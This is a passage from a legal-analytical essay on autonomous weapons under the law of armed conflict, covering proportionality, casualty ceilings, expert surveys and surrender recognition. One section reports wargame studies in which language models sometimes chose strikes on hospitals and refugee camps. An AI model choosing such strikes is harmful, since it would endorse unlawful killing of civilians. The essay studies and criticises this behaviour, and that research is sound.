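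Whether a mission is lawful can depend on whether it counts as one attack or several. Suppose a weapon will destroy ten launchers, nine in empty fields and one beside a cellar where thirty people are sheltering. If the mission is one attack, the commander weighs thirty deaths against the destruction of all ten launchers. If each strike is a separate attack, the commander weighs thirty deaths against the destruction of one launcher, and that strike is much harder to justify.

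Existing law limits this kind of pooling. Additional Protocol I forbids an attacker to treat several clearly separated military objectives in a town as one when bombarding it. Boulanin and colleagues ask whether this rule prevents an army from programming a weapon to strike several distinct targets on one mission, or allows this if the targets belong to a larger, coherent objective. On military advantage, the ICRC takes roughly the second view. If an army sends loitering munitions against enemy radars as part of a wider assault on an air-defence system, it may judge the value of each strike in light of the assault, which must be a finite event with defined limits. Unconnected strikes need separate assessments. This is sensible, but a commander has to know at activation that the strikes will be connected, and can have little assurance of that if the weapon searches a wide area for anything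 matching its target profile.

Sari's account depends on where an attack begins and ends, which he notes is disputed but does not settle. If each strike is a separate attack, something has to assess proportionality every time the weapon picks a target. If the whole search is one attack, then by his reasoning nobody can complete the assessment until the weapon has chosen its last target, when it may already have destroyed all the others.

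## Whether a machine can judge that civilian harm is excessive

Applying the proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) requires three tasks: estimating how many civilians an attack will kill or injure and what civilian property it will damage, estimating the military advantage, and deciding whether the harm is excessive in relation to that advantage. A machine could do one of these tasks well and another badly, whether it does them when the weapon is activated or when it strikes.

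### Estimating civilian harm

Armed forces already forecast civilian harm using a set procedure called collateral damage estimation. French doctrine from the joint doctrine centre, CICDE (2014), treats such an estimate as essential before any use of weapons. The estimate helps the commander weigh the risk to civilians against the expected advantage, but the commander still makes that judgment.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff (2015) organise the American procedure around five basic questions. A version of their instruction from 2009 words them roughly like this:

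1. Can we positively identify the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected buildings within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could another weapon, or another way of attacking, reduce the harm and still achieve the mission?
4. If not, how many civilians will the attack probably kill or injure?
5. Is that excessive for the expected advantage, and must a more senior commander decide?

Analysts answer the middle three questions largely with tables and software. Materials for a Joint Chiefs of Staff training course (2026) include a casualty estimation worksheet and tables of "collateral effects radii", the distances within which each weapon is dangerous.

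Suppose a planner wants to bomb an air-defence radar near a clinic (the figures are invented). The clinic has 600 square metres of floor. A table gives one person for every 30 square metres by day, so about 20 people are inside. The blast will reach a quarter of the floor, where five people will be, and about half of them will die, so the estimate is 2.5 deaths. At night the table gives one person for every 300 square metres, and the estimate falls to 0.25. The estimate falls to zero with a smaller bomb whose blast stops short of the clinic.

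Now suppose that eighty people who have fled the fighting are sleeping in the clinic, and nobody on the planner's side knows. The larger bomb, dropped at night, will kill about ten of them. The planner's arithmetic was correct, but the estimate was too low by a factor of forty.

Mistakes of this kind happened in NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, which a committee reviewed for the prosecutor of the United Nations tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY). On 12 April an aircraft released a guided bomb at a railway bridge just before a passenger train reached it. The person guiding the bomb noticed movement at the last instant, too late to divert it, and at least ten people died. A month later NATO bombed what it said was a military camp and command post near the village of Korisa, killing as many as 87 civilians, most of them refugees. The 2009 American instruction openly excludes passing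 civilians whose presence is unknown, as well as secondary explosions, such as those of ammunition stored at the target.

The method's estimates may also be biased. Defense Daily, a trade publication, reported an argument that the American model may underestimate deaths in some situations and overestimate them in others, and that overestimates keep commanders from making lawful attacks. Recalibrating the model could correct both errors, but only if someone establishes how many people each strike killed. A program trained on an army's own records would miss the same kinds of deaths that the records omit.

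This task suits a machine best of the three. Most of it is counting and multiplication, and a munition with a camera can keep counting until seconds before impact. Such a munition might have detected the train sooner than a person did. But the refugees in the clinic are indoors, so an overhead camera is no better than the table for finding them.

### Why a target's value depends on the campaign

The ICRC's commentary, which the committee quotes, interprets a "concrete and direct" advantage as one that is substantial and relatively close. This excludes advantages that are hardly perceptible or likely to appear only in the long term. But even a close advantage usually depends on events far from the target.

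On 23 April 1999 NATO bombed the headquarters of Serbian state television in Belgrade and killed sixteen people who worked there. Broadcasting reportedly resumed within hours, and General Wesley Clark, who commanded the campaign, later said NATO had known the station would find other ways to transmit. The ICTY committee considered more than this brief interruption. It treated the building as one part of a communications network with more than a hundred relay sites, which Yugoslav forces also used and NATO was attacking as a whole. On that basis it found the death toll "unfortunately high" but not clearly disproportionate, and recommended against an investigation.

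This way of counting pools strikes across a whole campaign, which favours the attacker. To be fair, it must also weigh all of the campaign's civilian deaths against all of its gains. The committee mentioned such an overall assessment but offered no way to carry one out.

An autonomous weapon's sensors cannot detect a target's military value. A radar may be worth little while nine others nearby can cover the gap, but a great deal once those nine are gone. It transmits the same signal in both cases, and a munition that has lost contact with headquarters has no information about how many are left. A computer at headquarters, with access to the plan and the latest damage reports, would be much better placed to estimate the radar's value. Headquarters could also give the munition a value for each type of target before launch, but then people have made the estimate, and it starts to go out of date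 immediately.

### Why the law gives no exchange rate

Even if perfect estimates showed that destroying a radar would save one aircraft and kill three civilians, the law does not state whether three is too many. The committee said the principle is much easier to formulate in general terms than to apply, because the comparison is often between unlike quantities and values. It gave two easy cases. An attacker may not bomb a refugee camp whose only military significance is that people there are knitting socks for soldiers. The law should not, however, forbid an air strike on an ammunition dump merely because a farmer is ploughing a field in the area.

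Between those extremes, the committee listed four questions that the law leaves open:

- what relative values to give to military advantage and to harm to civilians
- what to include in each total
- over what period and area to measure them
- how much danger commanders must accept for their own forces in order to spare civilians

States had practical reasons not to define excessive civilian harm with a number. A government would have had to announce how many civilians it was prepared to kill to destroy a tank, and an enemy could then have protected each tank by keeping more civilians than that beside it.

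The committee proposed using the values of a "reasonable military commander". It accepted that a human rights lawyer and an experienced combat commander would probably value things differently, and that commanders from different armies would not always agree in close cases. But it expected commanders to agree in many cases where the harm was clearly disproportionate.

In the trial judgment in *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), which concerned a Bosnian Serb general whose forces besieged Sarajevo, the ICTY judges asked whether a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's circumstances, making reasonable use of the available information, could have expected excessive civilian casualties. Their test did not mention commanders. One incident they considered was the shelling of a football match in June 1993. Soldiers were present, but the judges held that attacking a crowd of about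 200 people, including many children, would clearly have been excessive whatever the advantage of hitting those soldiers.

Under the wording of the Galić test, people outside the armed forces can also make the judgement, which is probably better for civilians. But both tests specify only whose expectations count and what information that person may use, so neither helps an officer or a programmer decide whether three civilian deaths are too many for destroying one radar.

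Both tests also assume that a person is judging. Jensen (2020), in *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict*, rejects that assumption for the rules on precautions. He argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but not human judgement, which leaves room for machines that may one day do the analysis as well as people or better. He cites the Japanese lawyer Masahiro Kurosaki, who regards the human-centred reading as merely a product of the law's history. The wording of Article 57 gives some support to the ICRC's view that only people may make these judgements, since it refers to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". But the more important gap in Jensen's argument here is that a machine can only do the analysis as well as people do if there is some way to tell a good answer from a bad one.

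### Asking experts for a number

One way to look for a good answer is to check whether experts agree on one. *Unreliable Protection* (De Wijze, Statman and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment with 289 academics from 11 countries who work on the law or ethics of war, 234 American and Israeli officers, and 960 members of the American public. *The Difficulty of Determining if Collateral Harm to Civilians in Wartime* (Statman, Sulitzeanu-Kenan and Mandel, 2019) gives a fuller account of the same experiment.

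Every participant read about a war in its second week, in which one state has invaded another to annex territory. In one scenario the defending side can attack the invader's main headquarters, which has considerable strategic value. In the other it can attack a relatively small air base, one of three, which has only tactical value. Both targets are next to densely populated areas, the opportunity will probably be gone by tomorrow, and no other method would cause less harm. Participants who accepted the target as legitimate then named the largest number of civilian deaths that would be permissible. They could instead reply that no deaths were permissible, that almost any number was, or that they could not give a reasoned answer.

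| Group | Headquarters: median answer | Headquarters: middle half of answers | Air base: median answer | Air base: middle half of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academics | 125 | 50 to 500 | 50 | 15 to 100 |
| Officers | 50 | 30 to 200 | 50 | 20 to 100 |
| American public | 47.5 | 10 to 100 | 40 | 12 to 100 |

The answers vary widely even without the most extreme ones in each group. With those included, the officers' average for the small air base was 30,888 deaths, because of at least one enormous answer. As a rough standard of agreement, Statman and colleagues required that the range of the middle half of a group's answers not exceed the median. None of the expert groups met this standard for either target. Academics from outside the United States came closest, with a ratio of 1.15 for the headquarters, and American officers were furthest from it, with 5.43 for the same target. Nationality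 explained some of the disagreement, since Israeli officers accepted fewer deaths than American ones, but differences in academic field or combat experience did not explain it.

The experts did better in other respects. They mostly avoided the answers "none" and "almost any number", which the public chose much more often. On average, the academics and officers also accepted more deaths for the headquarters than for the air base, as the rule requires, though the officers' median was the same for both. *Facts, Preferences, and Doctrine*, an earlier experiment on targeted killings by Sulitzeanu-Kenan, Kremnitzer and Alon, likewise found that the judgements of 331 legal experts responded to relevant facts. The 2019 report also describes academics as open to bias, for instance from the order of the scenarios, but none of those effects was statistically significant at the 5% level.

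The experiment may overstate the problem. Only 66 of the academics and 99 of the officers named a figure for the headquarters, so the table describes a minority of each group. Participants were also asked for the maximum number of civilian deaths they would accept, whereas a commander normally has an estimate for one attack and must decide whether to approve it. People who disagree about the maximum can still agree about the attack. Three quarters of the officers who named a figure for the headquarters put it at 30 or more, so at least that share would have permitted an attack expected to kill 25 civilians. The officers who named a figure would have been divided over an attack expected to kill 100.

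The scenarios also left the military advantage vague. Mordechai Kremnitzer, an Israeli law professor whose reply accompanies the 2019 report, suggests that participants disagreed partly because they imagined different advantages. An officer who thought that destroying the headquarters would end the war in a week could accept 500 civilian deaths, and one who expected the enemy to move to a reserve bunker could accept 30, even if both valued civilian lives equally. The experiment cannot separate disagreement about the value of the target from disagreement about how many civilian deaths a given advantage justifies.

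### Whether disagreement counts against the machine

One possible conclusion is that nobody can program this judgement, because people share no standard for a machine to copy. Raanan Sulitzeanu-Kenan, one of the survey's researchers, told the Israel Democracy Institute's *Study Reveals* that the team had hoped experts would supply the coefficient linking military value to permissible deaths, "but they couldn't".

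An army does not need everyone's agreement to choose a figure. It could follow the strictest quarter of its officers and program a weapon to attack an air base only if the weapon's estimate is fewer than 20 civilian deaths. The weapon would then be more consistent than the officers. The real obstacle to coding the judgement is the variety of facts that can change it. The page-long scenarios fixed the progress of the war, the alternatives and the time available, but real attacks differ in all of these and more. Experts adjusted their answers when the target changed, and a table of figures for each type of target could do the same, but it could not adjust for any of the other facts.

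The opposite conclusion is that human judgment is a low standard for a machine to meet. Even the middle half of officers' answers ranges from 30 to 200, so a machine that answers anything in between seems to do as well as they do. This is a fair reply to critics who compare machines with an ideal commander, but it is a weak argument for using a machine, because some answers within that range may be wrong.

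If an army installs one officer's lax figure in a thousand munitions, every one of them applies it. That officer alone would approve only the attacks that reached their desk, and stricter colleagues would refuse others. The participants also answered alone, without the lawyers, intelligence staff and superiors who would question a figure of 3,000 in a real headquarters. A machine should be compared with that whole process, which the experiment did not test.

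Amichai Cohen, another Israeli law professor who replied to the study, thinks looking for a number misunderstands the rule. In his view, states left "excessive" vague on purpose, and the rule protects civilians mainly by making commanders gather intelligence, plan to reduce harm, give warnings and investigate afterwards. He writes that no court has ever convicted anyone for excessive harm alone, and that in the few cases where international courts convicted someone of disproportionate attacks, the attackers had also neglected precautions. If Cohen is right, a machine that produced a plausible figure without considering a smaller bomb would have missed most of what the law requires. His view fits the courts' decisions well, but it offers little protection to civilians when an attacker takes every precaution and the harm is still far too great.

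The researchers do not want to abandon the rule either, because experts can still recognise attacks whose harm is plainly excessive. In a philosophical sequel, *In Bello Proportionality*, some of them doubt that experts can give practical guidance and propose applying virtue ethics, which asks how a person of good character would act. That would make the judgement even harder to hand to software. Kremnitzer suggests methods that would make this easier. He would have planners ask how much harm to their own civilians they would consider justified if the enemy gained the same advantage, and translate the advantage into lives saved wherever possible. He also proposes mock trials to make up for the lack of case law. A few hundred reasoned verdicts would help officers and give engineers something to test a machine against.

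### Limits that people set in advance

A machine has no set rate for weighing civilian harm against military advantage, so the usual answer is a preset limit on civilian harm, like those of Schmitt and Thurnher and Arkin's governor. People could set this limit for each type of target, and the weapon would then only have to estimate the harm and compare it with the limit.

For years, the United States used casualty limits to determine who had to approve an attack. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) cites research by the law professor Gregory McNeal, who worked from leaked documents and testimony. In the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an attack expected to kill 30 civilians counted as high-collateral and needed approval from the defense secretary or the president. In Afghanistan in 2008, the threshold for referring urban strikes up the chain of command was reportedly 35.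 An attack below the limit could still be unlawful, and the officer in charge still had to judge it. An autonomous weapon with a casualty limit has no officer to do this, so the limit replaces that judgment.

American doctrine dropped the limits in 2018, according to Defense Daily. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch defended them in that publication as a "forcing mechanism" that made commanders discuss, before they entered a theatre of war, how many civilian casualties were acceptable. Lloyd Austin, the general who later became defense secretary, was known for giving commanders flexibility when a limit would have blocked a strike. That flexibility may have weakened the protection of civilians, but it shows that officers treated the numbers as open to argument. Critics of such limits worry that soldiers come to treat them as allowances, as some reportedly did in Gaza.

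A ceiling can also become wrong while the harm stays the same. Suppose an air force plans to fly 40 sorties a day for ten days past an enemy radar. The planners expect to lose one aircraft over the 400 sorties if the radar survives. They decide that destroying it is worth up to two expected civilian deaths and load that ceiling into a munition that can estimate harm. The radar stands beside a house, and the munition correctly estimates the expected deaths from an attack at 1.5.

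| Start of day | Sorties still to fly | Aircraft saved by destroying the radar | Deaths acceptable at the planners' own rate | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 1.0 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 280 | 0.7 | 1.4 | 1.5 |
| 6 | 200 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 |
| 11 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 |

On day 11 the campaign is over. The munition finds the radar, compares 1.5 with 2 and strikes. Its sensors worked and its arithmetic was correct, but it has probably killed one or two people for no military gain. The radar may still have some value, for instance if the air force expects to return. If it has none, it is no longer a military objective, like the barn once the shells were gone, and the attack is unlawful however small the civilian harm.

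The table also shows that the ceiling was out of date long before the campaign ended. By the fourth morning, 1.5 deaths exceeded what the planners would have accepted at their own rate. The law does not require a constant rate, but the ceiling stayed fixed while the advantage shrank every day.

The planners could have entered a ceiling on civilian harm that fell over time, or given the ceiling an expiry date. Software could apply either, but if a ceasefire ended the campaign on the fourth day, a schedule written on the first day would be wrong and someone would have to change it. Using a munition that flies for only two hours does not solve this, because the ceiling may sit in a settings file for months before an officer in another unit launches the weapon without asking what the number was for. The officer who activates the weapon therefore needs to know what the ceiling is, and when and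 why somebody chose it.

Even an up-to-date ceiling has two other weaknesses. The first is that an expected value hides the range of possible outcomes. Two expected deaths may mean that two people are certainly in the house, or that there is a one in fifty chance of a hundred children in a school, and many commanders would treat these differently. The second is that a ceiling for each strike does not limit the total. Twenty munitions with 1.5 expected deaths each will kill about thirty people without any of them exceeding its limit. In the Kupreškić case in 2000, judges at the Yugoslav tribunal suggested that repeated attacks in the grey area of the law might together be unlawful even if each one seemed lawful. The ICTY committee was more cautious, holding that a series of lawful attacks does not add up to a crime. On either view, only someone who can see all the strikes can judge the total.

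Preset limits on civilian harm work best where few civilians are at risk and the limits hardly matter. For a radar on an empty headland, the limit can be zero, so the weapon doesn't have to weigh civilian lives against military advantage. The higher the limit, the more it depends on an estimate of military advantage that somebody has to keep up to date.

### Tests of language models

A language model can read a campaign plan, so it could at least take into account facts that a table of fixed limits on civilian harm leaves out. The Pentagon has begun to bring such models into planning. Its Thunderforge project, awarded in March 2025 to a team including Scale AI, Anduril and Microsoft, is meant to draft operational plans and test courses of action in simulated wargames, with people overseeing it. These are decision-support systems, but they are also the most likely source of any software that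 tries to judge proportionality as a whole.

Toby Drinkall, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, tested how OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's LLaMA 3.1 choose targets. In each simulation, one model played the governments of six unnamed countries in an air conflict lasting fourteen turns. Each turn, every country chose three actions from a menu of thirty, which ranged from diplomatic messages to air strikes. The menu included five strikes on military targets, five on "dual-use" targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on purely civilian targets such as hospitals and refugee camps. Drinkall ran 30 simulations for each model, ten set in each of the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East.

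He counted the strikes on civilian and dual-use targets and gave each target a casualty score, the average number of civilian deaths in three real attacks on that type of target from the past ten years. A bridge scored 5, a railway station 30 and a hospital 210.

| Model | Simulations with at least one civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
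| LLaMA 3.1 | about two thirds | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | about one third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | about one sixth | 0.90 | 14.77 |

All three models sometimes attacked targets that no commander could lawfully choose. The choice of model mattered more than the region, although only LLaMA and Gemini showed a statistically significant difference in the number of civilian strikes. These strikes were a small share of the 252 actions in each simulation, in which six countries took three actions on each of fourteen turns. LLaMA chose a civilian target about once in 73 actions and Gemini about once in 280. Either rate would be alarming in an adviser that a headquarters consults hundreds of times a day.

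The average casualty score per civilian or dual-use strike rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Drinkall presents this as growing tolerance of civilian harm, which is plausible, but the measure can't establish it. Every bridge scores 5 and every railway station 30, regardless of the time of day or whether anyone gave a warning. The rise therefore shows that the models picked different kinds of target, but not that they would accept more deaths for the same target later in a war.

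The study also does not test proportionality as the law defines it, because Drinkall did not score military advantage. Bombing a hospital full of patients breaks the rule of distinction regardless of military advantage, but whether striking a power station is excessive depends on what the power is for, which the simulation does not measure. Drinkall acknowledges other limits. Half the actions on the menu were strikes, which may have encouraged the models to attack, and there was no comparison with people. Officers given the same menu might have done better or worse. The three models have also been superseded, so their error rates are weak evidence about current models, though the method could be applied to any model.

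Related experiments supply part of what is missing. Drinkall cites a 2024 wargame by Lamparth and colleagues that compared models with national security experts and found that the two differed in how aggressive they were and how readily they proposed using autonomous weapons. In 2025 Mavi and colleagues gave models plainly unlawful targeting orders and measured how often they refused. Refusing to bomb a refugee camp is necessary, but officers already agree on such cases, and a model could pass that test every time without being able to judge whether striking a radar beside a house would cause excessive civilian harm.

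A direct test would keep the target fixed and vary one fact at a time. A model that applied the rule correctly would allow fewer deaths for the radar on day six than on day one, and would reject the attack once the campaign was over. Its answer would stay the same if only the country's name changed. Researchers could give a model the headquarters and air base scenarios in the same words that the academics and officers read, and compare the answers. This would show whether the model responds to the right facts and ignores the wrong ones, which is as much as the experiment could establish about the experts. If the model answered "50" for the headquarters, it would match the median officer, but that would not show that 50 was right.

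## Whether a machine can tell when force is no longer necessary

The munition that struck the radar on day 11 could not detect that the campaign was over. The need for force can also end because the target changes between activation and strike. A soldier may surrender or pass out, or a lorry that carried troops in the morning may be carrying vegetables by noon. People who learn of such a change can hold their fire, but an autonomous weapon will do so only if its sensors detect the change or somebody can still switch it off.

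### Signs of surrender and of wounds

Article 41 of Additional Protocol I prohibits attacks on anyone who "clearly expresses an intention to surrender", or who cannot defend themselves because they are wounded, sick or unconscious. The rule echoes Rousseau's claim that soldiers who lay down their arms cease to be enemies. It applies only if the person commits no hostile act and does not try to escape. It also protects people whom the attacker did not recognise as hors de combat but should have.

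No treaty lists the gestures that count as surrender. Soldiers on land usually drop their weapons and raise their hands. Tank crews turn the turret backwards, open the hatches and climb out. According to the ICRC, some states, including Belgium and France, treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to talk. At Goose Green in the Falklands in 1982, some Argentine soldiers raised a white flag, and gunfire killed a British lieutenant and two of his men as they came forward to accept what they took for a surrender. The shots may have come from other Argentines who had not seen the flag.

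Wounded soldiers give even less consistent signs. The ICRC mentions people who lie unconscious, gesture incoherently because of pain, or move towards the enemy's line to get medical help, which can look like an attack. When sensors reduce movements to shapes, a man putting down his rifle to raise his hands can resemble a man bringing his rifle to his shoulder. A weapon may also make the opposite mistake and treat a soldier with a shattered leg as out of action when he is still shooting and therefore still a lawful target. The weapon has to judge whether someone can still fight, which is difficult when a person lying still could be unconscious, asleep or aiming.

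Sparrow (2015), in *Twenty Seconds to Comply*, grants that machines may become good at finding soldiers. A machine might look for any human-sized source of heat within half a metre of a radar reflection typical of a firearm. But a man who has just dropped his rifle at his feet could still match that description. Sparrow argues that to recognise surrender, a machine must work out what people intend. Someone who surrenders intends to stop fighting and submit, and intends to show this so plainly that the enemy would be negligent to miss it.

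The machine would also have to detect fake surrenders. Pretending to surrender to gain an advantage is perfidy, which the law forbids. If a weapon spared everyone with raised hands, troops could raise their hands whenever it appeared and return to their guns once it had gone. Sparrow also notes that a weapon with no soldiers nearby cannot take anyone prisoner. People who had honestly surrendered to it might be entitled to rejoin the fighting after a reasonable time if nobody came for them. Armies could then treat every surrender to a machine as a trick.

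### How reliable the weapon must be

Sparrow describes three standards that a machine might have to meet. Suppose that soldiers in combat notice 80 of every 100 genuine surrenders, and that soldiers who take every reasonable care notice 95 (both figures are invented). A machine that detects 90 would spare more people than the soldiers it replaces, and Sparrow thinks that anyone who judges the rules of war by their consequences should accept it. But it would still miss more surrenders than soldiers who take the care we already demand of them. A stricter critic could require the machine to detect nearly all surrenders, since people who have surrendered have a right not to be attacked and machines need not share human limits.

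Sparrow does not choose between these standards. The careful soldier's standard seems the most defensible, because an army owes its enemies at least as much care when it sends a machine as when it sends a soldier.

Sometimes the weapon does not have to recognise surrender, because a person can check for it at launch. Sparrow's example is a homing torpedo, which may run for up to forty minutes before it hits. If the enemy ship surrenders during that time, its destruction is a tragedy but not a crime, because the captain who fired had checked that it was still fighting. Sparrow calls this arrangement a "tight leash", in which the weapon also chooses among only a few targets that somebody is already watching. When a weapon is on a "long leash", such as an underwater drone that hunts warships across a wide area, nobody has checked whether the ship it finds has surrendered.

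According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the United States and Britain hold that people may exercise their judgement well before the weapon engages a target. That is reasonable for facts that stay the same, such as whether the target is a howitzer. But the person who activates the weapon cannot know whether someone will later surrender, and can only estimate how likely that is. Sparrow is torn about weapons that operate long after launch. He thinks the user might properly accept responsibility for the risk of striking someone who has surrendered if that risk were low enough. Yet it still seems wrong to him to launch something that could strike months later whether or not its target has surrendered.

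Sparrow also considers a "surrender beacon", a radio signal for machines to hold their fire. Ships and tanks could carry one, but it would be hard to equip every infantryman, and militias would not have them. The beacon would also solve the problem only if no other sign of surrender counted, and then a soldier whose beacon had a flat battery could not surrender to a machine. Sparrow prefers to confine autonomous weapons to kinds of fighting where the question of surrender seldom arises, such as attacks on submerged submarines, or where the signs are easy to detect, as with ships' flags and lights. This would work, but it would rule out using the weapons in most fighting on land.

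### Attacks that leave no survivors

The law also forbids denying quarter, which means ordering or threatening that there will be no survivors, or fighting on that basis. The ICRC argues that using weapons that target people but cannot recognise surrender or incapacity may break this rule, especially in swarms or otherwise on a large scale.

An invented example shows why scale matters. An army sends thirty munitions that attack human shapes against a platoon of thirty soldiers. The first ten munitions kill ten soldiers and wound another ten too badly to fight. The eleventh detects twenty living people, half of whom it is not allowed to strike. If each remaining munition kills someone, the whole platoon dies, although no officer ordered this.

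Whether this counts as denying quarter depends on what the rule demands. If it forbids only a deliberate refusal of mercy, an officer who wished the munitions could spare the wounded has not broken it. Sparrow points out that the rule might instead require armies to safeguard the opportunity to surrender, which the munitions remove. The treaty's wording somewhat supports this stricter reading, since it bans not only ordering that there be no survivors but also conducting hostilities on that basis. An officer who uses the munitions knowing they will keep striking until nobody is left comes close to conducting hostilities that way.

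Defenders of autonomous weapons reply that the law requires less of an attacker than this suggests. Reeves and Thurnher (2013), who reject the ICRC's position on capturing or killing, hold that soldiers must accept a clear surrender but need not offer the enemy a chance to make one. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* adds that the person surrendering must make the intention clear, so the attacker need not guess at it. It argues that machines can reliably recognise standard gestures such as raised hands, and cites claims that some South Korean sentry guns already do. Even if those claims are true, a gun guarding a fixed position has an easier task than a munition crossing a battlefield.

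The same article compares an infantryman clearing a trench with a pilot strafing it. The infantryman can hear screams and see who is holding a weapon, while the pilot has almost no way to tell whether the first pass left men wounded. The law judges each on the information reasonably available to him, so the pilot may lawfully do things that would be crimes for the infantryman. Artillery crews also cannot see whether someone is raising a hand to surrender, and nobody thinks that makes artillery unlawful.

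This is a good answer for a munition that dives on a heat source at high speed. It is weaker for a quadcopter hovering ten metres above a trench with a camera that can pick out a rifle. If a soldier in the trench raises his hands, the camera records it, and the quadcopter lacks only the software to interpret the gesture. An army that sends such a weapon is more like an infantryman who has decided not to look than like the pilot, who could not have seen more.

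The article concedes that a weapon guaranteed to kill every enemy combatant would be unlawful. A note adds that such weapons need at least a minimal ability to recognise people who are out of the fight, or commanders must use them in ways that avoid the problem, such as single strikes. In the example, the officer could send ten munitions, then have someone check the trench before sending more.

### Surrenders to drones and robots in Ukraine

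Russian soldiers have already surrendered to drones. Articles of War's *The Legal and Practical Challenges of Surrendering to Drones* (2023) describes a Ukrainian programme called "I Want to Live". A Russian soldier arranges a meeting place through a hotline and waits there for a quadcopter, then raises both hands and keeps looking at it. The operator moves the drone up and down to acknowledge the surrender, and the soldier follows it to Ukrainian troops.

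Some lawyers have argued that ground troops can never surrender to an aircraft because its crew cannot take them into custody. During the Iraq war, an American helicopter crew received that advice and killed two insurgents who were trying to surrender. Articles of War rejects this view and compares a drone operator to a lone infantryman sent to escort prisoners. It also quotes the Pentagon's law of war manual, under which soldiers may not refuse a surrender just because guarding prisoners would be inconvenient. But the comparison depends on a human operator who sees the raised hands and responds.

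In July 2025 Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade published footage of an attack on Russian fortifications with drones and explosive ground robots. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First* reports that as another robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians inside held up a cardboard sign saying they wanted to surrender, which Ukrainian forces spotted through a drone. Two survivors then followed drones to Ukrainian lines. The Kyiv Independent (2025) attributes its account to the brigade's own statement. The details are uncertain, because a column in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), apparently about the same attack, gives seventeen prisoners instead of two and has a robot broadcasting a demand to surrender or die. A person understood the cardboard sign at once, but probably no one would have thought to list it among the gestures a weapon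 should recognise.

In January 2026, an armed ground robot captured three Russian soldiers, who approached it one at a time, took off their gear and lay down beside it. Euromaidan Press' *Ukrainian combat AI-robot takes captive three Russian soldiers* calls the robot autonomous, but Litnarovych, in *This Ukrainian AI Robot Just Captured Three Russian Soldiers*, describes the same model as remotely operated. Remote operation is more likely, since "autonomous" in such reports often means only that nobody was sitting inside. In March, drone operators forced four soldiers to surrender after the group had advanced about 26 kilometres through a gas pipeline, according to UNITED24 Media.

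*Russians surrendered to Ukrainian robot without knowing it was robot* (Euromaidan Press, 2026) describes soldiers who heard a machine gun nearby and surrendered, unaware that it was mounted on a robot. The Ukrainian unit combines such robots with foot patrols, so people were probably close by.

None of these reports describes a weapon that recognised a surrender by itself and held its fire. Most come from the units or companies involved, which have good reason to publicise successful captures but not the shooting of someone trying to surrender. The reports are good evidence that soldiers will surrender to a machine, and that a person watching through a camera can accept the surrender.

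### A weapon with no life to protect

The best argument that machines could kill fewer people is that they would not shoot out of fear. Arkin, who designed the ethical governor, argued that a robot does not need to protect itself and so does not have to shoot first when it is unsure. It can take risks that might kill a soldier, such as waiting, calling out a warning, or moving closer for a better look, and it can accept its own destruction.

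Suppose a soldier enters a cellar and a man turns round holding something. There is a 90% chance that the man is about to shoot and a 10% chance that he is surrendering. If the soldier waits a second and the man is hostile, the soldier dies half the time. Waiting therefore gives the soldier a 45% chance of dying, while firing carries a 10% chance of killing a man who was surrendering. Most people would forgive the soldier for firing.

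If the soldier is replaced with a robot that costs $20,000, waiting costs the army an average of $9,000, or 45% of the robot's price. An army that programs the robot to fire without waiting accepts a one in ten chance of killing a surrendering man to save $9,000, which amounts to valuing his life at less than $90,000. On these figures the shot is very hard to defend as necessary, even if a hostile man's life counts for nothing.

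The reasoning fails if other people depend on the robot. If ten soldiers are following it into the cellar, losing it may get some of them killed, so there is again a case for firing. Phalanx cannot wait either, because a missile that gets past it will hit a ship with sailors aboard.

The law reflects only part of this. Most military lawyers recognise no duty to wait before attacking enemy soldiers who have not clearly surrendered, whatever the risk to the attacker. If the ICRC is right that there is sometimes a duty to capture, robots would make that duty apply more often by reducing the risk to soldiers. The argument for waiting is stronger when the person in the cellar might be a civilian, because how much checking is feasible depends partly on the danger to the attacker's own troops. A soldier may reasonably refuse to approach a dark doorway, but an army that can spare a robot has less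 reason not to check.

Remotely controlled robots have no lives to protect either, and their operators can read a cardboard sign. The argument is therefore a stronger case for taking soldiers out of danger than for letting machines choose targets. It supports autonomy only where the enemy has cut the radio link or events move too fast for an operator to respond.

Armed forces would also probably not build weapons that wait before attacking. Sparrow discusses a proposal by John Canning, an early participant in the American debate, for weapons that attack only forces that are currently firing. Enemy troops would soon learn to stop shooting when such a weapon came near, and they would be entitled to, since ceasing fire to avoid attention is not perfidy. The weapon would stop them from firing while it stayed overhead, but it could not attack them as they moved up or dug in, and few armies would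 give up the ability to do so. Armed forces would have even less reason to make a loitering munition wait, because its battery is running down and it can neither hold a prisoner nor fly a second mission.

Reusable robots with guns are more promising. Their owners gain something from holding fire, since prisoners provide intelligence and troops don't have to storm a trench that the enemy gives up. Ukraine's brigades seem to have learned this, but people operate their robots.

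### Recall, time limits and self-deactivation

A weapon does not have to detect the end of the fighting, because its users will usually hear of it. They need a way to stop the weapon, and there are three main ones:

- **Recall.** An operator orders the weapon to return, disarm or destroy itself. Only this method responds to news as it arrives, but it requires a working link and somebody who remembers that the weapon is still out there.
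- **A time limit.** The weapon stops searching, and perhaps destroys itself, after a set period. This works without a link, but somebody has to choose the period before anyone knows when the need for force will end.
- **Self-deactivation.** The weapon goes dead because some essential part, such as a battery, runs out. This is a backup in case the self-destruct charge fails.

If an army can choose between a weapon that its users can switch off in time and one that they cannot, the ICRC thinks the duty to minimise civilian harm may require the first. It asks that weapons nobody can switch off have a self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, with a backup, for when they no longer serve the military purpose of the launch. But a munition cannot detect that its purpose has lapsed, so in practice engineers would have to give it a timer based on someone's guess about when that will happen.

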